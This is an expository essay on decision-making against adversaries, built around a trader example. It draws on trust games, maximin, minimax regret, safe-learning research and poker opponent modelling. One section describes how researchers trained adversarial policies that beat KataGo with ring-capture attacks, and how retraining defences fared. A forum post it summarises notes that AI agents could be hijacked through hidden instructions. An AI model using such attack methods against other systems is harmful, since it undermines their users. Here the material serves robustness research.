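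Their second argument concerns fat-tailed risks, in which one event can outweigh all the others. Wealth has a fat-tailed distribution, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion people. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as human weight, no single case matters much to the total, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Past averages are a poor guide to fat-tailed losses. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million adds $10 to the average cost of a trade, which is enough to cancel the trader's gain. Yet the trader has a 99.9% chance of completing 1,000 trades without suffering that loss. Taleb and colleagues cite the financial crash of 2008, which followed two decades of stable data that had reassured people who relied on historical statistics.

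Taleb and colleagues derive a version of the precautionary principle from these arguments. Under it, people should not take an action that may cause severe harm to the public unless those who propose it supply near-certain scientific evidence that it is safe. They reserve the principle for harm that could spread through a whole system and be irreversible, such as human extinction. They recommend severe limits on genetically modified crops but not on nuclear power, because they think harm from a nuclear accident would be more contained. They treat an individual's decision to "bet the farm" as a matter of personal preference, so their principle wouldn't require the trader to refuse.

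Critics worry that people will apply the principle too widely and give up reasonable risks. Taleb and colleagues reply that they have limited it to ruin. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had earlier objected that strong precautionary principles also forbid precautions, because holding back carries its own risks. Limiting the principle to ruin doesn't fully answer him. If banning a crop had even a tiny chance of contributing to a global famine, the principle would count against both the ban and the crop.

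Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. Pascal's mugger could easily exploit them by claiming that refusing him will end all life on Earth.

They could answer that his threat isn't a genuine risk. They allow people to treat some risks as having practically zero probability, such as natural variations that life on Earth has survived for three billion years. But elsewhere they say that surviving so far is no evidence against ruin. Even a very long record is problematic here, since nobody would be around to count the years if one of those variations had ended life. The argument from repetition avoids these difficulties because it works with any finite loss large enough to prevent recovery.

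### Learning when one mistake is fatal

Someone who doesn't know the odds might try to learn them with a no-regret rule, which guarantees only that average regret will shrink towards zero. That can happen even if the learner makes a terrible mistake, because each later round reduces the mistake's effect on the average.

The guarantee also takes longer to become useful when the worst possible loss is larger. Suppose a trader chooses between accepting and refusing each trade and always finds out later what both choices would have earned. A standard bound on total regret over T trades is R × √(T × ln 2 / 2), where R is the gap between the best and worst result. With a possible gain of $10 and loss of $5,000, the bound falls to $1 per trade after about 8.7 million trades. With a possible loss of $5 million, that takes about 8.7 trillion trades. In reality, a trader who refuses an offer rarely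 learns what it would have earned, which makes learning harder.

One way around this is to let the learner test an action without suffering its consequences. In one model, the learner picks an action each round and decides at random whether to test it or use it. A test reveals the reward and the danger but earns nothing. The probability of testing rises with the estimated danger and reaches 100% at a set limit, so the learner never uses an action whose estimated danger reaches that limit. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. Over T rounds, both the number of tests and the regret grow roughly as T to the power of 5/6. Ignoring constants, that is about 100,000 tests in a million rounds, and the proportion of tests falls slowly as T increases.

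The model requires at least one action that is always safe. A trader can refuse an offer, but a self-driving car in fast traffic can't make itself safe by doing nothing. The model also requires estimates that never understate the danger and don't overstate it by too much in total. An adversary would look for an action whose danger the learner had underestimated.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that each round either chooses an action itself or asks what a mentor would do and does that. The payoff for a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner's regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

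Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, which is much stricter than the usual standard. If a learner runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every round and the mentor runs none, the average shortfall is only 0.001 per round. But after 5,000 rounds the learner has less than a 1% chance of having avoided catastrophe, so its regret is over 0.99.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. Any learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. An adversary can present so many kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, that the learner can't ask about them all.

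The result changes if the mentor follows a rule simple enough that a learner could work it out if mistakes were recoverable. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero. They also assume that using the mentor's answer from one situation in another lowers the payoff by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. The algorithm doesn't require the value of that multiple or any observation of the learner's payoffs.

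An adversary who can choose any order size can make even a very simple rule too hard to learn. Suppose the mentor accepts every order below a certain size, which could be any number. The adversary can always propose an order halfway between the largest the learner knows is safe and the smallest it knows is unsafe, so the learner can keep making mistakes forever. If some randomness prevents the adversary from choosing sizes that precisely, the rule becomes learnable, and Plaut and colleagues' guarantee applies.

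The guarantee also limits only how much worse the learner does than the mentor. If a hostile counterparty can fool an experienced dealer, a trader who copies the dealer has no regret by this measure but still loses the money. Asking for help protects the learner from its own ignorance, but not from an adversary who has found a weakness in the mentor.

### Strong Go programs and weak opponents

The board game Go provides a direct test of whether playing extremely well on average protects a player from an opponent looking for weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. While planning its moves, the adversary could check what KataGo's network would do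 in any position.

The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo stronger than any human. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, the adversary won 72% of games.

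The adversary was a poor Go player that amateurs could beat, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo, which beats professionals. Amateurs, the adversary and KataGo therefore can't be ranked in a single order of playing strength. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. The 97% win rate then means that KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.94 out of a possible 1, which nobody would have guessed from its results against ordinary opponents.

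People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, beat a KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games on a public Go server, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by building up from small local patterns, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often new attacks beat each version. "Positions searched" is roughly how many positions the defending program examined before each move.

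| Defence | Attack | Positions searched | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same, with newer attacks added, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
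| Same | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. The separately trained attack on the nine-round version won only 4% of games once the defender searched 4,096 positions. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when the defender searched 65,536 positions. Most defended versions could beat the attacks they had trained against, but the researchers could still find new attacks that worked, often with a small fraction of the computing power used for the defence. To people, the rings differed only subtly and were no harder to defend against, but KataGo's training on one kind didn't reliably carry over to the next.

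Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning through self-play is part of the cause. When a program plays only copies of itself, little in its training pushes it to explore positions that it never creates. Its long, clean training record therefore comes from games against an opponent with the same blind spots. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or using methods that aim directly for an equilibrium, which have worked in poker and the board game Stratego.

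KataGo's average strength has continued to grow. According to AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks of their own, which analyse games significantly better at about the same speed. The announcement doesn't include results against ring attacks, and the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason not to assume they are immune.

KataGo's recent results against the best human player also measure its ordinary strength. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). He won the deciding game by securing territory and avoiding complicated fights. Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible" (*World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, International Business Times Australia). The 2022 adversary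 beat KataGo without a head start, even though it lost to amateurs.

Newer work on other games shows the same gap. *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained programs for competitive Pokémon, and the best won some matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. When the researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat the highest-rated program in each of four categories, it won almost every game. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) found that two card-playing programs of nearly equal strength differed by 28 points against opponents trained to exploit them. That figure is less certain because the researchers trained only one opponent for each program.

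These attackers could practise as often as they liked against a program whose way of playing never changed, and many real adversaries lack those advantages. A trader who meets a stranger once, and whose methods nobody has studied, is much harder to attack in this way. But secrecy is only a partial defence, because an opponent can practise against someone who makes decisions in a similar way. Wang and colleagues' attack also worked on other Go programs that the adversary had never practised against, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which nobody had yet adapted. That win rate is more than ten times the trader's break-even share.

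## What refusing costs

If one counterparty in 1,000 is hostile, a trader who refuses 10,000 offers gives up $99,900 from ordinary people to avoid losing $50,000 to about ten cheats. Refusing costs $49,900 on average. If three in 1,000 are hostile, accepting the same offers loses $50,300 on average. Wrongly refusing can therefore cost about as much as wrongly accepting, but it is harder to notice because no money leaves the trader's account.

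### Whether people expect too much betrayal

Economists measure trust between strangers with a game from *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). The game was designed to exclude reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment. Two anonymous players, a sender and a receiver, each get $10. The sender can pass any part of their $10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver then decides how much to give back. A selfish receiver gives back nothing, so a sender who expects selfishness should keep the $10.

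In the first version, 30 of the 32 senders passed something on, and the average amount sent was $5.16. On average, senders got back 50 cents less than they sent, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent. New players then saw a summary of these results before playing. The new senders sent about as much as the first group but got back an average of $1.10 more than they sent. The evidence that the new receivers were more generous is weak, since the difference in repayments was significant only at the 10% level.

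Trusting a stranger therefore lost money in the original experiment, and *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that many later experiments found the same. The average across a wider set of experiments is slightly better. Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness* collected 84 replications from 29 countries, and their *Trust games* (2011) extended the collection to 162. *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports that senders passed on 50% of their money on average and receivers returned 37% of what was available to them. When the experimenter triples the money, a sender breaks even if a third of it comes back, so a 37% return gives the sender a small profit.

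Trust pays better in a simpler game that Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning have often used. The sender either keeps $5 or gives it all to the receiver, in which case the experimenter quadruples it to $20. The receiver then either splits the $20 evenly or keeps it all. Sending has a higher expected value than keeping if more than half of receivers split the money. In *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011), 62% did. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, puts the usual figure at about 75%.

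| Experiment | Money multiplied by | Average return per dollar sent |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, first version | 3 | $0.90 |
| Same, after players saw earlier results | 3 | $1.21 |
| Johnson and Mislin's average return rate, applied to tripled money | 3 | $1.11 |
| Fetchenhauer and Dunning | 4 | $1.25 |
| Usual result of the same game | 4 | $1.50 |

Players in the simpler game typically underestimate the share of receivers who split the money by 20 to 30 percentage points. Senior managers at an international bank guessed at least 15 points too low in each of 51 seminars. *Why So Cynical?* reports that paying people for accurate guesses didn't remove the error.

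The likely cause, as Ali and colleagues also suspected, is that people rarely learn that someone they refused was honest. To test this, the researchers showed participants 56 short videos of receivers and had them decide whether to trust each one. Some participants learned what every receiver had done, and by the end their guesses were no longer too low. Others learned the outcome only when they had sent money, as in ordinary life, and they stayed as pessimistic as participants who learned nothing.

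But pessimistic people don't always refuse. In earlier studies with the simpler game, players expected fewer than half of receivers to split the money, yet about 70% of players sent it. Fetchenhauer and Dunning then truthfully told some senders that their chance of meeting an honest receiver was 46%, which made sending the money worth $4.60 on average, less than the $5 they could keep. Only 29% of these senders would bet on a lottery with the same odds, but significantly more would trust the receiver. The researchers think people dislike showing a particular person that they distrust them.

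When people set their terms in advance, they can be too strict. In a study by Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, senders could keep $10 or hand it to a receiver who would return either $15 or $8. Handing it over has the higher expected value if more than 29% of receivers return $15. On average, people required a 54% chance of getting $15 before they would trust a receiver, but only a 37% chance in a lottery with the same payoffs. A later study only partly confirmed this difference. For someone with those two thresholds, being cheated is about $3 worse than losing the same money through bad luck. An expected-value calculation can include that dislike as an extra loss, but $3 would add little to the trader's $5,000 loss.

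Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite studies in the United States and Germany in which trusting people later earned more over periods of up to nine years, even after controlling for earlier income, education and health. They also cite a 2025 study that found no significant effect. Other survey research suggests that people with moderate trust earn the most. The most trusting are cheated more often, the least trusting miss profitable opportunities, and either extreme costs about as much income as not going to college.

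### What laboratory strangers can't show

The trader can't learn from any of this how many counterparties are hostile. If a quarter of them behaved like the selfish receivers and took $5,000 each, accepting an offer would lose $1,242.50 on average. The experiments show that people are too pessimistic when about three in four strangers are honest, but didn't test whether people are also too pessimistic when 999 in 1,000 are.

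Laboratory receivers also aren't adversaries in the relevant sense. The experimenter pairs them with senders, so they can't look for an easy target, and they have no time to build a false reputation. A swindler who would spend $2,000 on forged papers has little reason to take part for the chance of keeping $20.

Ordinary customers may be more honest than the receivers in laboratory trust games, because customers have to consider the law and their reputations. It is also hard to interpret the senders' choices purely as bets on being repaid. Kovacs and colleagues had 7,236 adults in six countries play a trust game, and the best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave in another game where the recipient could return nothing. Many senders may have intended part of what they sent as a gift.

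### How an adversary can exploit caution

An adversary can profit from a refusal as well as from an acceptance. Suppose the trader refuses the next 100 offers whenever someone reports a cheat in the market. Each false report then costs the trader $499 in expected profit. A rival who accepts those offers instead gains that expected profit, so could spend almost $499 on spreading a false report and still expect to come out ahead.

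In the original game, where an opponent could choose to be a cheat, refusing had an exploitability of zero. But if the opponent can only spread rumours and the hostile share stays at one in 1,000, the trader can guarantee an average of $4.99 per offer by ignoring the rumours. Refusing because of them therefore has an exploitability of $4.99 per offer.

Ignoring every report would be just as careless, since some are true. Suppose five counterparties in 1,000 are hostile if a report is true, and one in 1,000 if it is false. If nine reports in ten are false, the average share after a report is 1.4 in 1,000, and the trader should keep accepting. If only half are false, the average is three in 1,000, and the trader should stop. The trader needs to know how often reports are true, and whether the person making this one would gain from a refusal.

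Bets can mislead a cautious person in a similar way. Some writers on rational belief suggest that anyone offered a bet should either accept it or change their beliefs until it no longer looks attractive. *Bets and updating* (Rischel, 2019) points out that someone who adopts the other side's odds after every offer, even a five-cent one, is hard to exploit by betting but "very easy to fool".

For example, a farmer's grain will be worth $40,000 if the government bans exports and $100,000 if it doesn't. She thinks each is equally likely, so she values the grain at $70,000. A dealer offers to bet 45 cents against her 5 cents that the ban will pass, which makes sense for him only if he thinks a ban is at least 90% likely. She refuses the bet and adopts his odds. She now values the grain at $46,000 and sells it to him for $50,000. By risking 45 cents, the dealer has gotten her to sell for $20,000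 less than her original estimate.

The dealer's bet would have been better evidence if he had staked a large sum, though she should still have compared the stake with what he could make on the grain. Her mistake is an extreme case of overreacting to evidence.

Rischel makes the problem harder by imagining two beings, Omega and Omicron, who can predict both the outcome of an election and how a person will respond to any bet on it. Omega mainly wants money, so it offers bets that the person will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants the person to believe something false, so it offers bets that the person will refuse but that will shift their beliefs in the wrong direction. A person who accepts a bet is therefore probably dealing with Omega and will lose, while one who refuses and adopts the offered odds is probably dealing with Omicron and will be misled. The person seems forced to refuse a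 bet while still believing it is a good one.

One reader replied that if the predictors are good enough, neither would approach a person who plans to refuse and keep their old beliefs, because it would gain nothing. The odd combination of beliefs would then never arise. Real adversaries predict less well and will sometimes approach such a person anyway, so a person who gets an offer has to consider which kind of adversary is more likely to have made it.

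Bookmakers regularly face this problem. In a comment on Rischel's post, the writer Gwern says they restrict well-informed bettors to small bets and use those bets to correct their odds. They lose a little money but gain information they would miss by turning these customers away. An adversary could still mislead them with small losing bets, so they need to know which customers have been right before.

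### Why exploitable systems often work

Many activities continue even though they look too easy to exploit. *What can we learn from insecure domains?*, a forum post, gives the examples of cryptocurrency, where one wrong click can lose someone all their money; computer security, where attackers constantly probe any machine open to the internet; and nuclear weapons, which it calls horribly insecure and error-prone. The post notes that clever people have a financial incentive to exploit the flaws in the first two, but ordinary users rarely lose everything. It predicts the same pattern for AI agents within two years, with millions of people letting them spend money even though attackers could still easily take them over with hidden instructions.

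The post asks for a general explanation, but its critics doubt that there is one and think each system works for its own reasons. Banks block suspicious payments and reverse fraudulent ones. Careful owners of cryptocurrency keep most of it offline. A buyer who pays after delivery risks little, and a court is unlikely to enforce a deal that depended on tricking the buyer. Nuclear powers watch each other and threaten retaliation.

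The law and the value of a good reputation reduce the share of people who try to cheat, while payment after delivery reduces what a cheat can take. A trader who looks only at how an attack could succeed will overlook both effects and refuse too often. But a trader can't rely on protections that belong to someone else. Online shopping may be safe for a customer whose bank refunds stolen money but still dangerous for a seller who has already shipped the goods.

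Critics also question how well these systems work. Many people have lost their savings to cryptocurrency scams, and one critic put thefts from pandemic relief funds at around $100 billion. The number of people still using a risky system can also mislead, because those it ruined have usually left. Suppose 1,000 traders accept every offer in a market where three counterparties in 1,000 are hostile, and dealing with one of them puts a trader out of business. After 500 offers each, about 220 traders are still in business, all with a perfect record and $5,000 in profit. A newcomer who asked only these traders would conclude that accepting every offer was safe.

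### Signs of refusing too often

A trader can look for the missing feedback by finding out what happened to the offers they refused. If other dealers accepted 1,500 of them without being cheated, that is about as informative as 1,500 clean trades of the trader's own, and enough to justify accepting. The trader should include dealers who have since closed, and check whether the other dealers had protections that the trader lacks. The comparison also fails if a cheat was targeting this trader, since the cheat might have dealt honestly with the other dealers or never approached them.

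Another sign is that the trader gives the same answer whatever the size of the possible loss. The break-even share of cheats is one in 501 if a cheat can take $5,000, one in six if he can take $50, and two in three if he can take $5. Under maximin, the trader refuses in all three cases. A trader who turns down the $5 risk as firmly as the $5,000 one either believes that most strangers are cheats or isn't taking the size of the loss into account.

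## Deciding how far to trust the estimate

A trader could ignore the estimate and refuse every offer, trust it completely and accept every offer with positive expected value, or trust it partly. Decision theorists disagree about whether the danger of exploitation can justify the last of these.

In *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares argues that a correct expected value already accounts for adversaries, so exploitability can't be a further reason to refuse. If a bookmaker scanned his brain and came back two days later with attractive bets, Soares would play as defensively as anyone while still maximizing expected utility, because the scan makes the bets worse than they look. When he sees no sign of an adversary, he bets according to the odds.

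The other side replies that adversaries look for the very cases where an estimate fails. Suppose one counterparty in 100 is a cheat, and the trader's checks catch every cheat on nine kinds of order but none on a tenth. If cheats bring all ten kinds equally often, one cheat in ten gets through, and an offer is worth 0.99 × $10 − 0.001 × $5,000 = $4.90 on average. Once the cheats find the gap, they all bring the tenth kind, the checks catch none of them, and the average falls to 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $5,000 = −$40.10.

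A trader who knows about the gap should expect cheats to find it, and the ordinary expected-value calculation then gives the right answer. A trader who only suspects a gap needs to estimate the probability that there is one. With these figures, accepting has a positive expected value if that probability is below about 11%. But past trades are little help in estimating it, just as KataGo's games against itself did not reveal that it was vulnerable to the ring attack.

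Economists call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* argues that such uncertainty is real and makes maximin tempting, but that maximin has serious problems. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever truly unable to assign probabilities, and calls all the rules for deciding without them "terrible".

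### Maximin over a range of probabilities

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in 1989. The decision-maker keeps a set of probabilities that all seem credible, calculates every option's expected value under each, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

If the trader thinks that between 0.5 and 1.5 counterparties in 1,000 are hostile, the lowest expected value of accepting is $2.49, so the trader accepts. If the range runs from 0.5 to three in 1,000, the lowest value is −$5.03 and the trader refuses. Unlike plain maximin, this rule allows some business with strangers, but the decision depends entirely on the top of the range. If the range includes every possible share of hostile counterparties, the rule is the same as plain maximin.

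The range can narrow as evidence comes in. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* applies this idea to repeated games. The player keeps a set of policies that very probably includes the opponent's real one, and starts to exploit the opponent after enough observations. With high probability, the player's expected payoff stays above what the safe policy guarantees.

Maximin over a range also explains why many people avoid Ellsberg's urn with the unknown mix. If red balls could make up anything from 40% to 60% of that urn, a $1 bet on either red or black might be worth only 40 cents, while the same bet on the urn with the known mix is worth 50 cents.

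But a person who flips a fair coin to pick the colour will win half the time whatever the mix, so the unknown urn is also worth 50 cents. The unknown mix is a reason for caution only if someone can change the balls after seeing how the coin landed. Maximin therefore fits decisions against an opponent who moves last and knows what the decision-maker chose, but it fits much less well when the facts are already fixed.

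### Objections to maximin over a range

Soares argues that the rule doesn't protect people from large losses. In his example, a player must choose drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes is on the table.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (expected value $3) | $2 for certain |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (expected value $5) | $10 for certain |

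If the player has no idea how likely each box is, the lowest expected value is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B, so the rule favours drawer A, which loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. A player who thought the boxes equally likely would expect $4 from A and $6 from B, and would choose B, where the money is certain.

Soares objects that people who follow the rule treat one kind of uncertainty as hostile and gamble freely with the rest. This is a good objection to using the rule as general caution, but it is weaker when there really is an opponent. An enemy who picked the box to minimize the player's expected winnings would pick Box 1, and an expected-value maximizer who knew this had happened would also choose drawer A.

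His second example is a tennis match that has already finished. A bettor who doesn't know the result reasons that the correct probability that each player won is either 0% or 100%. Under the rule, she would refuse to back either player even at odds of a billion to one, because the player she backs may already have lost. As with the urn, she could accept the bet if she flipped a coin to choose the player, but a rule that requires this is a poor guide to decisions made in ordinary ignorance.

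Soares also thinks an agent's utilities should account for its caution. He would refuse to pay $1 million for a bet that returns $2,000,001 if a coin landed heads, and would refuse the same bet on tails. He would accept the two bets together, since the pair earns $1 for certain. All three choices maximize expected utility for someone who would be hurt more by losing $1 million than helped by winning it.

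He does accept the rule as a rough habit for people who find it useful. People are overconfident, and those who offer them bets usually have ulterior motives. This applies to much of the trader's situation, but he treats maximin as a remedy for bad estimates, not as a better standard than expected utility.

### Minimax regret

Unlike maximin, minimax regret takes into account the profit given up by refusing. It selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the hostile share is either 0.5 in 1,000 or 3 in 1,000. The trader's largest regret from accepting is $5.03 per offer, at the higher share, and the largest regret from refusing is about $7.50, at the lower share. Minimax regret therefore favors accepting, while maximin over the same two shares favors refusing. Accepting a random 60% of offers reduces the largest average regret further, to about $3 per offer at either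 share.

An adversary could exploit this rule by adding an option that changes the trader's decision even though the trader doesn't take it. Suppose he also offers a bet that pays $10 if the share is three in 1,000 and costs $20 if it is 0.5 in 1,000. If the share is three in 1,000, the best choice would now have earned $10, so the regret from accepting the original offer rises to $15.03. The largest regret is $10 from refusing and about $27.50 from taking the bet, so the trader now refuses the original offer.

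In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) use minimax regret to study how much someone loses by being cautious when learning from data of unknown quality. They avoid maximin because a learner using it would assume the data were worthless and ignore them.

In the simplest case, the learner starts with two equally likely possibilities and gets one signal, which could be anything from no better than a coin flip to perfectly reliable. Someone who knew how reliable the signal was would be between 50% and 100% confident in what it indicates. The learner should settle on 75%, which is never more than 25 points from that person's belief.

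In the worst case, an imagined adversary who controls the signals' quality weakens them as the number of signals, n, grows, so that each signal's advantage over a coin flip shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With four times as many signals, each would have half the advantage. This offsets the extra data, so the learner's worst-case regret never falls to zero, even with unlimited data.

If the signals really have a fixed quality better than a coin flip, the learner eventually finds the truth, but slowly. After n signals, the learner's error has shrunk roughly as e^(−C√n), for some constant C, whereas the error of someone who knows the quality shrinks exponentially in n. Ignoring constants, the cautious learner needs about 10,000 signals to learn what the other person learns from 100. Che and colleagues call this gap the price of robustness. It arises because, with enough data, the learner always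 treats the evidence as weaker than it is. Such underreaction can also protect a bettor with the right prior from an adversary's bets.

### Giving the worst case extra weight

A simpler way to hedge is to keep one estimate and add some weight to the worst outcome:

score = (1 − ε) × expected value + ε × worst outcome

For the trader, the expected value is $4.99 and the worst outcome is −$5,000, so accepting has a positive score only if ε is below about 0.1%. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) describes a related rule that Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 for cases where the evidence is extremely sparse. The rule scores an option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes, without using the estimate. Under it, the trader should accept if the weight on the worst outcome is less than one in 501, which equals the break-even share.

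Adding a weight of ε to the worst outcome affects the trader's decision in the same way as assuming that an extra fraction ε of the seemingly ordinary counterparties are hostile. If ε is the trader's probability that someone has found a way past the checks, it belongs in the expected value calculation, and Soares is right that no new rule is needed. Exploitability is a separate reason to refuse only if the trader sets ε higher than any probability they would defend.

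Someone might do that because they don't trust their own estimate of the probability. They would then be using maximin over a range, since the score is the lowest expected value across all beliefs that keep a weight of 1 − ε on the original estimate. This has the same difficulty, because if the break-even value of ε is 0.1%, the trader would accept with ε at 0.05% and refuse with it at 0.2%, and has no record to help choose between them.

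### What a belief can gain and lose

In a game, a player can measure what each degree of trust would gain and risk. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. She can guarantee an average of zero by showing each side half the time.

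Suppose she believes that her opponent always shows heads. She follows that belief with weight λ, showing heads in a fraction λ of rounds and playing the safe mix in the others. The best response to an opponent who always shows the same side earns 1 point per round. If she is right, she earns λ per round and falls short of the best response by 1 − λ. If the opponent always shows tails instead, she earns −λ and falls short by 1 + λ.

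| Weight on the belief (λ) | Gap if the belief is right | Gap if it is completely wrong | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

No other way of using the belief does better on both counts. To miss out on at most 1 − λ when she correctly expects heads, she must show heads with probability at least (1 + λ)/2. By the same limit, when she expects tails she can show heads with probability at most (1 − λ)/2. If she expects tails but the opponent always shows heads, she earns at most −λ, so her gap is at least 1 + λ.

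The best weight depends on how reliable her belief is. If it is right with a known probability c, and otherwise as wrong as possible, her average gap is:

c × (1 − λ) + (1 − c) × (1 + λ) = 1 + λ(1 − 2c)

The expected value changes at a constant rate as λ changes, so an expected-value maximizer picks an extreme value of λ. She trusts the belief completely if c is above one half and plays safe if it is below. If her belief were usually wrong by accident, she could do even better by betting against it, but an opponent who knows her policy would remove that profit by responding to whatever she actually does.

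If she limits her risk by refusing any gap above 1.25, she should take a middle course and set λ to 0.25, even when c is 90%.

Doubt about c may also be a reason not to trust the belief completely, depending on how she handles it. Suppose c could be anything from 40% to 70%. If she averages these figures to 55%, she trusts the belief completely. If she uses maximin over the range, she plays safe, because following the belief loses points at 40%. If she minimizes her maximum regret, she sets λ to two-thirds, which makes her regret about 0.13 points per round at either end of the range.

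### Hedging against a wrong model in poker

More complicated games offer better compromises than matching pennies. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tested how well a best response to one poker program does against others in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750.

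They watched each of seven programs play, built a model of it, and computed an approximate best response to the model. The table shows four of these responses and a program that plays close to equilibrium. The averages cover all eight opponents.

| Policy | Against its target | Worst result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | +137 | −231 | −129 |
| Response to A60 | +2,170 | −701 | −142 |
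| Response to A80 | +1,048 | −557 | −148 |
| Response to S1239 | +106 | −89 | +3 |
| Near-equilibrium play | no target | 0 | +56 |

Every response beat the program it was designed for, but most did badly against other opponents. A60 was so weak that the response designed for it won 2,170 per hand, yet every response designed for another program lost to it. Small errors in a model also reduced winnings. S1239 and S1399 come from the same equilibrium-finding method and differ only in how long it ran, but the response designed for S1399 won 30% less from S1239 than the response designed for S1239 did. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the success of opponent modelling in games with hidden information as quite limited so far.

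Johanson and colleagues reduce the danger with a restricted Nash response. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever is worst for the player. For instance, someone who has studied an old version of a program might expect the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The player then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. The result ranges from ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 to a full best response to the model when p is 1.

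For every p above zero, the resulting policy wins the most from the modelled opponent among all policies whose exploitability is below some limit. A player can therefore vary p to look for the best policy within the risk they will accept. In the poker tests, the player could greatly reduce exploitability by giving up only a little of the gain against the modelled opponent.

Poker allows this because a player makes many different decisions and can start with the changes that win a lot from a particular opponent but expose the player little to others. In matching pennies the player has only one probability to adjust, so each extra point of gain adds a full point of exploitability.

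The restricted response also supports Soares's side of the dispute. An expected-value maximizer would choose it if they believed there was a probability of 1 − p that the opponent would counter their policy, so they would reach a middle course without a separate penalty for exploitability. But they would still need to choose p, and a model built from past hands can't show how often the next opponent will depart from it.

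### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Another way to limit the danger of exploiting an opponent is to risk only what the opponent has already lost through mistakes. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm had conjectured that nobody could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. According to Jeary and Turrini, they later disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their methods keep a running total of the opponent's "gifts", which are mistakes that lose value even against equilibrium play. The player departs from equilibrium only when this total is at least as large as the most the departure could lose on average.

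In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent has an extra throw, a blank that loses a point to everything. A player who uses the even mix has a guaranteed average of zero. If the opponent throws a blank, the player gains a point more than that guarantee and can now risk one point. If the player thinks scissors will come next, they can throw rock. If the opponent throws paper instead, the player loses the point and goes back to the even mix, no worse off than at the start. If scissors comes, the player has two points to risk.

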